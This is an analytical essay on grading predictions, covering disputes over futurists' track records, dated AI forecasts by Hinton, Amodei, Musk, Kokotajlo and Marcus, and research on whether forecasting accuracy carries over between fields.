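Luu mainly objected to vague wording. Arb had scored as unambiguously right a statement that society "may well" use computers to their fullest to foster human creativity. Luu would not have scored it at all, because "may well" is compatible with either outcome. Arb also counted as a correct prediction a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb had warned that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a year and a measurable result. Luu argued that Karnofsky had nevertheless compared their hit rates with his own much more precise forecasts.

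Karnofsky also left out near misses, along with the ambiguous cases, while Luu counted them as misses. Suppose a writer has 40 hits, 40 clear misses and 20 near misses. Karnofsky's method gives 50%, Luu's gives 40%, and Kurzweil's, which counts near misses as correct, gives 60%. This choice doesn't explain the whole gap, since Luu found that the three novelists still scored well above the futurists he graded when near misses counted against them.

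Graders also disagree about how much credit an easy prediction deserves. Arb gave credit for a forecast that pollution would become more apparent and attempts to deal with it more strenuous. Luu would have left it out because it only says that a trend will continue. Armstrong had told his raters not to penalise triviality, since many things look obvious only afterwards. His instruction is sensible if the aim is to measure accuracy, but it allows a forecaster to raise his score by adding safe predictions to bold ones. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe, such as the absence of a global economic collapse. Arb's separate difficulty rating is the best solution, although it is also a matter of opinion. Karnofsky, for example, disagreed when Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions.

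Finally, neither man was a neutral judge. Karnofsky's larger argument depended on long-range forecasts being worth something, and Luu complained that Karnofsky's errors all favoured that view. Luu was sceptical of such forecasts and graded alone. He did not look up a few technical items on Kurzweil's list because the rest of the record was so poor. Even on his most generous count, Kurzweil got only seven of 62 predictions right, or 11%.

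Karnofsky's evidence is enough to reject the claim that nobody can say anything useful about the world 30 years ahead. It gives little reason to trust a particular date, because few of the predictions he used included one. He also argued that current forecasts of advanced AI should do better than the novelists' casual remarks, because the forecasters weigh evidence and state probabilities. Luu replied that a probability is no better than the guesses behind it. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thought this input was a guess.

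### What did the accurate predictors have in common?

Since none of the listed futurists did well, Luu looked elsewhere for people who had. Yegge, who had worked at Amazon, got 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading, and 7 or 8 if getting the direction right was enough. Luu was even more impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and others foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. He thought these people shared a detailed knowledge of their subject and a habit of examining their own mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially.

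This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the futurists did badly. Luu acknowledges that he chose the accurate predictors from memory, and people remember predictions that came true. He argues that Yegge, at least, was not just lucky, because Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. That defence does not cover the Microsoft memos. They gave no dates, so Luu judged them by their general vision, a much looser test than he applied to Kurzweil. Expert knowledge was not enough even at Microsoft, where Steve Ballmer, a later chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

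### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Larger studies provide a base rate for comparison. Fye and colleagues graded published technology forecasts and found that about 38% or 39% of those made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made further ahead did. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged about three-quarters of them accurate. Forecasts about information technology did better than those about technologies with physical effects.

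Kurzweil's record looks fairly ordinary beside these figures. Fye and colleagues found rates close to his 42% at ten years and somewhat below his 24% at twenty years. The 86% he gave himself would be extraordinary. These comparisons are rough, because the studies used different definitions of a prediction and a success. Asimov's success rate of about half at 30 years or more is over three times the long-range rate in Fye and colleagues' study. He may have been that much better than other forecasters, but it is at least as likely that his predictions were easier to satisfy.

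### Narrowing the gap

Many of these disputes would have been smaller if the graders had fixed their criteria before they started. Kurzweil said most people would own more than one computer by 2019. Luu marked this false for people in general but thought it probably true of wealthy people in rich countries. Raters following Armstrong's rules would have considered only the United States. A grader can also decide in advance how late an event can happen and still count, and how many people must use something before it is "common". Graders should then apply the same rule to optimists and sceptics, for example on remote help in Brooks's dispute over driverless cars.

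Graders should also work from a complete list, or from a random sample drawn from it, as Armstrong did in his first attempt. Kurzweil rightly complained about a critic who listed three of his correct predictions and five supposedly false ones and left out nearly all the rest. Diamandis's use of the 86% figure shows the opposite danger, since few of his readers would have checked the list he cited.

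Several graders are better than one, especially if they don't know whose predictions they are reading. One of Armstrong's readers suggested showing half the graders the opposite of a prediction, for example that a technology would not be ubiquitous. If 60% agree with the original and 55% of the others agree with its opposite, the two add up to 115%, so some people are agreeing with whatever they read. The reader suspected that this would happen with Kurzweil's predictions, as it does with horoscopes. But it is hard to hide whose predictions they are, because a curious grader can search for the text online.

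Publishing the grade for every item lets other people check the result. Luu could challenge the 12% only because Armstrong had released the ratings. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed in response to their criticism. Luu corrected his own post after a reader showed that a futurist had not made one of the errors Luu listed. He called his mistake fairly major. It did not change his conclusion, but he noted that it could have if the forecaster had made only a few errors.

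## How have individuals' dated predictions about AI turned out?

A one-sentence prediction with a deadline should be easier to grade than a chapter of Kurzweil's. Five people have made well-known predictions of this kind about AI. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of language models. Musk gives dates for AI as well as for self-driving cars.

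The table scores at least one claim by each of them in the same way. A plus sign means the event had not happened by the latest available evidence, so the figure is a minimum. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs.

| Said | Claim | Deadline | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Software could replace them, legal rules aside | Not met | 5 years+, too early |
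| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Share of new code at firms in general | 20% to 40% at most firms in January 2026 | 4 months+, too early |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | AI matches the best humans in every intellectual field | Not met | 11 months+, too early |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI first beats humans at the board game Diplomacy | 2025 | First such win | Late 2022 | 2 to 3 years, too late |
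| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Best score | 74.5%, and 81% at the end of the year | 4 months+, too early |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025 | The leading AI company has annualized revenue of $18 billion | End of 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Marcus, April 2024 | No AI is smarter than any one human | Through 2025 | As for Musk | Correct | None |
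| Marcus, bet with Miles Brundage | AI can do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | A panel of judges | Open | |

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten years". The podcast Data Skeptic also records his advice that people should stop training radiologists, and his comparison of the profession to a cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates the prediction from the advice, and the prediction should be scored on its own.

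Later accounts often alter Hinton's prediction. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes it as a claim that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years. Hinton's actual claim was narrower and allowed more time.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, which means his five-year prediction failed even for image analysis. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that he thought AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate.

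The ten years ended in November 2026. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, proposed a strict test of whether deep learning could replace radiologists completely by that month, except where the law requires a trained doctor. Hinton's prediction failed that test. It might pass an easier one, such as whether software beats the average radiologist on one kind of scan. But Hinton didn't specify a kind of scan or a measure, and success on one kind would have been a poor reason to stop training radiologists.

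The prediction was a much worse guide to employment. Gans writes that radiologists are thriving. Some spend much of their time on image-guided procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel, which a program that reads scans can't do. Hinton has also said he overlooked the elasticity of healthcare, meaning people use more of it when it becomes cheaper. If each scan takes less time to read, hospitals may order more scans and need just as many radiologists.

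Hinton's advice also needed a much longer forecast than the one he gave, because anyone choosing a medical speciality in 2016 needed to know about demand for it in the 2030s and 2040s. A doctor who was in college when Hinton made the prediction was still in the second year of residency when writing about it in The New Republic in 2024.

### What did Amodei mean by "the code"?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that after a year it "may" be writing essentially all of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of the event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The first deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest. The second statement can't be refuted because he said only that it "may" happen.

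He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that week as 90% of "all the code produced". Anthropic's defenders have since read it as a claim about Anthropic. The choice changes the verdict:

| What "the code" means | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code at firms in general | 20% to 40% at most firms other than Anthropic, January 2026 | Missed by a wide margin |
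| Code at Anthropic | Over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Late, but close |
| The code of one Anthropic product, Claude Cowork | Almost all, January 2026 | Met after the deadline |

The first and third figures come from Fortune (2026), which concluded that the prediction was largely true of Anthropic but not of code overall. Fortune gave the deadline as six to nine months, three months later than the one Amodei had set. The second figure is Anthropic's own, from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which also reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

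*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the narrower reading seven months after the talk. Amodei had recently made a remark to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that journalists took to mean the 90% had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research thought this was a fair summary of his words but that the claim was false. Anthropic's later figure supports that judgement. If Claude had been writing 90% of the company's code in October 2025, it would be odd for Anthropic to report only "over 80%" the following May, unless the two figures measured different things.

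Amodei's prediction should be scored on the broad reading, because a journalist understood it that way at the time and Amodei added no limit. On that reading, he was badly wrong. But someone who thought he was exaggerating, and concluded that AI would still be writing very little code a year later, would also have been badly wrong. Fortune notes that AI's share of code at ordinary firms had been about zero three years earlier.

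Amodei later told the podcaster Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is reasonable for the three years he was looking back over, but almost any result would fall within it if the forecast were for six months ahead.

Anthropic expects "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this forecast in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The article gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but said it was unfortunate that the company had made no intermediate predictions.

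### Musk's dates for AI

Musk's dates for self-driving cars moved later as the deadlines passed. His date for AI that surpasses any individual moved earlier.

| Said | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, to Jack Dorsey | AGI | 2029 |
| March 2024, on X | Smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| March 2024, on X | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 |
| April 2024, interview | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
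| Same interview | Smarter than the smartest human | "Next year, within two years" |

The source for the X posts is Boys Who Cried AI, a small archive of failed predictions. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported the guess about the end of 2025. The phrase "within two years", which allows until April 2026, comes from HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024). Musk had made a sounder statement in late 2023 than any he made the following spring. According to Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk*, he told the British prime minister that AI would overtake the smartest human but that it was hard to say exactly when.

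Both deadlines from the interview have passed. In November 2026 the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up work at one leading company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), human researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, whereas a system smarter than every one of them would not need their direction.

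Musk's prediction that AI would be "smarter than any one human" has some support. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*, from late November 2026, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. If the proof holds, AI has helped to do something in mathematics that no person had managed alone. But Musk's prediction covers more than mathematics, and the proof came almost a year after his date. He may turn out to have been only a year or two early, a far smaller error than most of those he made about self-driving cars.

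His predictions for 2029 are still open. Quartz quotes him in the interview defining the harder one by comparing AI with all humans working together and using computers, a milestone he thought was "probably five years away". No one has proposed a test for it.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that described the following five years of AI. "He got it all right," according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which then lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted. AI beat humans at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, about three years sooner than he expected. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had helped Kokotajlo write his next scenario and was introducing it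 to readers, so he was not an independent judge. He also gave an overall impression rather than a count of correct predictions.

That next scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but less useful. The timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication it was faster than the authors' medians. It is therefore unfair to treat 2027 as the year they all expected, though the numbers in the scenario can still be graded.

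Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, it estimated how fast events were progressing compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. At that rate, something the scenario places 20 months after publication would take about 31 months.

They graded 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The mean score was 0.75 and the median was 0.84. They preferred to average within categories first and then across them, which gave results between 0.58 and 0.66, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than its share of the list implied. This choice lowered the score, unlike the choices Kurzweil made when grading himself.

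Individual predictions varied widely around that average. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than the scenario's leading company reached that value. The authors also predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and they graded this prediction as broadly accurate.

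One score depends on which version of the prediction a grader uses. METR measures the length of coding task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system can complete. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters report both figures. For judging how well the forecast served readers, 0.66 is the better figure because readers saw the graph.

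Outside graders reached different verdicts on the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the end of September 2025, found reality only about a month behind the predictions for August, though its author admitted that these were the easiest to verify. Second Thoughts considered the authors' later figure of 65% flattering, because their score was just 17% for the pace at which AI was speeding up software research, which matters most to a story about AI improving itself. One of the authors replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. That is a fair explanation, but it means the scenario's starting point was wrong.

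### From too fast to too slow

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own calculations. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the old one, because it drops the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them is reasonable when updating a forecast, since old items may be a poor guide to the current pace. But those predictions had come due, so they should still count when judging the forecasters' record.

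The authors also acknowledged political and social misses. The scenario has China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, and they thought they would have heard by then if it had happened. They doubted that the leading companies had the security it described. Their biggest error was in predicting how many people would name AI as an important issue, although they wondered whether they had picked a bad survey to measure it.

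METR's November report estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the fastest of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

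If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The forecasters, who had found in February that their scenario was too fast, had this time relied on a model that was too slow. They published the failure and looked for its cause. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

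The evidence has serious limits. METR studied one company, and would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. The claim that staff were twelve times as productive comes from informal polls and interviews. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that faster timelines are warranted but thinks the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is less than 50%.

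Kokotajlo's changing dates will also make his forecasts harder to score. In February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029. By August his median for a similar milestone was November 2027. If coding is automated in 2027, the August forecast and the scenario should count in his favor, and the February forecast should count against him. Counting only the forecast that came true would be the same mistake as counting only Musk's latest date for a self-driving Tesla.

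### Marcus's bets

Marcus has a habit of offering to bet against predictions he doubts, which other commentators could copy. He and the writer Vivek Wadhwa challenged Musk's date of 2029 for AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). When Musk said in April 2024 that AI would surpass any human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus invited Musk to take the larger bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk accepted neither bet.

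Marcus would have won the 2024 bet but might well lose the earlier one. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page gave a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI would achieve more than two of the feats he had proposed. They gave 99% to reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it, and 90% to turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus was right that Musk's 2025 date was much too early, but his own prediction of what AI would still be unable to do in 2029 now looks too pessimistic.

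Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree on a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

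Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 20,000/22,000, or 91%. For Marcus, the threshold is 9%. If Marcus wins, the result will count heavily against Brundage's confidence, but it will not show that Marcus had predicted failure with much confidence himself. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

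Those odds are now almost two years old, and some tasks look much easier than they did. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reportedly exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is relevant to two of the tasks, formalising proofs and making a Nobel-quality discovery, though a judge would have to decide how much Alpoge contributed. But AI is still "remarkably bad" at writing, according to the same newsletter, and two other tasks are to write prize-quality books and screenplays. If AI fails at both, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all the other eight.

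Marcus's broader claims about deep learning are harder to score. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gives no date by which the wall should be apparent. The acceleration that METR found is hard to reconcile with a wall in the ordinary sense. His more specific complaint, that these systems are unreliable, has held up better. At the start of 2025 he predicted that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable. AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, made nearly the same prediction a few months later. Because the sceptic and the scenario agreed about 2025, being right about that year doesn't help a reader decide which of them to believe about 2027.

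Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on a forecasting site, lists what Marcus expects by 2029. One precise prediction is that driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of more than 100,000 people. Others depend on a single word, such as his prediction that "pure" language models will still hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), while other designs may do better. If a company connects its model to a search engine or a proof checker, it could be said to have refuted him or to have taken his advice. "Pure" leaves him the same latitude that "truly driverless" left Brooks, and it would help if he defined it before 2029.

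### Errors in both directions

Hinton, Amodei and Musk all predicted events too early. The 2021 scenario and the model Kokotajlo was using in August 2026 both placed several events too late. Whether forecasters were optimists has not reliably indicated whether their dates would be too early or too late.

Dated predictions about AI have tended to miss in different directions depending on the subject. Forecasts of test scores have tended to be modestly too high. Participants in a survey on AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But the leading AI companies earned about twice what participants had expected. One participant, scoring her own answers in Planned Obsolescence, found the same pattern and noted that it was the reverse of what people usually assume. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thinks forecasters should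 not change their minds much after overestimating test scores. Someone can expect high scores and still think AGI is far away because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

AI companies' revenue has continued to grow surprisingly fast. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue above $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Reuters reported that month, citing one source, that Anthropic had already passed $65 billion.

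Other predicted effects on society have not happened, so the error can't be measured in years. Radiologists kept their jobs, propaganda did not surge and China did not merge its AI projects. Each of these forecasts depended on the technology improving and on hospitals, voters or a government then responding in a particular way. A forecaster can be right about the technology and still not know how they will respond. Social effects do not always lag behind the technology, though, since revenue is also a social effect and it came faster than expected.

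These results don't support a ranking of the five. Hinton was looking up to ten years ahead and Amodei six months. Marcus chose which predictions to oppose, while Kokotajlo wrote a whole story, any line of which could turn out wrong. Musk and Marcus did disagree directly in April 2024 about whether AI would surpass any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus was right.

Several forecasts will come due soon:

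| Due | Forecast |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A crash in the AI market |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" |
| End of 2027 | The superhuman AI researcher expected by Kokotajlo and his colleagues |
| End of 2027 | Eight of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage |
| 2029 | Musk's AI smarter than all humans combined, and Marcus's list |

Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) have bet on whether there will be an AI crash by the end of December. One of their criteria for a crash is a quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Unusually, both stated probabilities: Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. If there is no crash by the deadline, Remmelt's Brier score will be about 0.06 and Marcus's about 0.002.

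## Does a good record in one field carry over to another?

Kokotajlo and Marcus can cite their earlier AI forecasts when they make new ones. Many other people who predict dates for AI milestones are known for work in other fields, such as forecasting wars and elections or building rockets. Their records are relevant to AI only if the skills behind them carry over to it.

### From one season to the next

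Forecasting skill lasts when the questions stay similar. The clearest evidence comes from the geopolitical tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied. An American intelligence research agency sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. In each of its four seasons, participants gave probabilities for political, economic and security events. The questions stayed open for weeks or months, and participants could revise their answers as news came in.

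Karvetski and colleagues tested whether people who did well in one season also did well in the next. They included only people who had answered at least five questions in each season, which left between 209 and 511 forecasters per pair of seasons. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. The correlations for the three pairs were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71, a mean of 0.70. Earlier scores predicted a forecaster's accuracy better than any other sign of skill the researchers tried. The correlation was 0.57 for the size of people's revisions (accurate forecasters made smaller ones) and 0.30 for the length of their written explanations.

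Even with a correlation of 0.70 between seasons, the best forecasters will tend to fall back towards the average. If someone finishes two standard deviations above average in one season, the best guess for the next is 1.4 standard deviations above average (0.70 × 2).

The correlation between past accuracy and accuracy on a single forecast was only 0.13, mainly because of luck. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a good forecaster says 80% while a poor one says 60%. If it happens, the good forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.16. But one time in five it won't happen, and then the poor forecaster does better, with 0.36 against 0.64. Over a hundred independent questions like this one, the good forecaster would come out ahead about 99% of the time, but few public figures have made that many scorable predictions.

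The 0.70 partly reflects diligence. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered, and someone who answers most of the questions one year will probably do so again. The figure also doesn't show whether accuracy carries over to a new subject, because each season's questions were of the same kinds and covered the same kinds of period.

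Some forecasting skill seems to carry over between fields. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research that found people who forecast accurately across domains. They also found that short tests of reasoning and numeracy helped to predict how well people would forecast economics, politics and entertainment. In tournament data, less accurate forecasters more often wrote explanations that showed extreme confidence, oversimplified the problem or looked for evidence on only one side. Karvetski and colleagues trained a model to recognise these habits, and it predicted accuracy almost as well in a separate forecasting study, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.51 in the tournament data. But good forecasting habits don't guarantee knowledge of a particular field, such as how fast language models are improving.

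### Superforecasters try AI

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts on the tournament's subjects. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on forecasts over short time horizons.

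Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in groups of their own kind, and finally in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the process. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

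By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table gives the forecast probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* for four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
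| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off each time. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as theirs. Multiplying the four ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 to one in the experts' favour if the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast AI systems were learning to read and reason. Counting them as one result gives a ratio of about three to one. This is a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI, but it doesn't suggest that they saw the progress coming.

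Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters caught up by doing better than the experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

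In both fields, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for climate technology, where little changed, but less accurate for AI. Someone who habitually expects little change will build up a good record in slow-moving fields, but readers can't tell from that record that the forecaster may do worse in a fast-moving one.

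The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did much worse, finishing 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. General forecasting skill therefore seems to be enough to beat the educated public on unfamiliar subjects, but not necessarily enough to beat extending the current trend.

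### Earlier tests on AI

The experts had not always predicted better than the forecasters. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI test scores a year ahead. They expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They greatly underestimated progress, and did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated it even more. Neither group has therefore been consistently more accurate, and both have repeatedly underestimated how fast test scores would rise.

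A third test compares fields on one forecasting site, Metaculus. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the site, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, as Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Metaculus's version of the log score gives zero to a forecast that treats every possible answer as equally likely, so a score above zero shows some knowledge. The site's users averaged 0.70 on the AI questions and 2.17 on all its numerical questions.

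About 70% of the AI forecasts did better than a guess made in total ignorance, but the site's good general record was a poor guide to its record on AI. Some of the gap may come from differences other than the subject. The AI questions could have been harder or had more distant deadlines, and different people may have answered them.

The users also erred in different directions, underestimating test scores but overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. A single correction for "optimism about AI" would therefore have improved some of their forecasts and worsened others.

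### Does short-run accuracy support any view of the long run?

In 2022, superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially about the risk of human extinction. If those who proved most accurate about 2024 had agreed about 2100, that would have been some reason to adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the risks each group expected by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and expected risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

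This doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's accuracy score, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The tournament also selected its participants, so it had few really bad forecasters to compare with the good ones. But on this evidence, neither people who expect catastrophe nor people who dismiss it can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

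One of the next questions to come due is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts (99% against 91%). The first outcome could therefore badly damage a superforecaster's reputation, while the second would improve it very little.

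### A year ahead, by people who follow AI

The forecasters in the survey on AI in 2025 were a very different group, because they were predicting only about a year ahead on a subject they followed closely. AI Digest ran the survey, and most of the 421 participants came through its X account and newsletter. Epoch AI found that 73% said they had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

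| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
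| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

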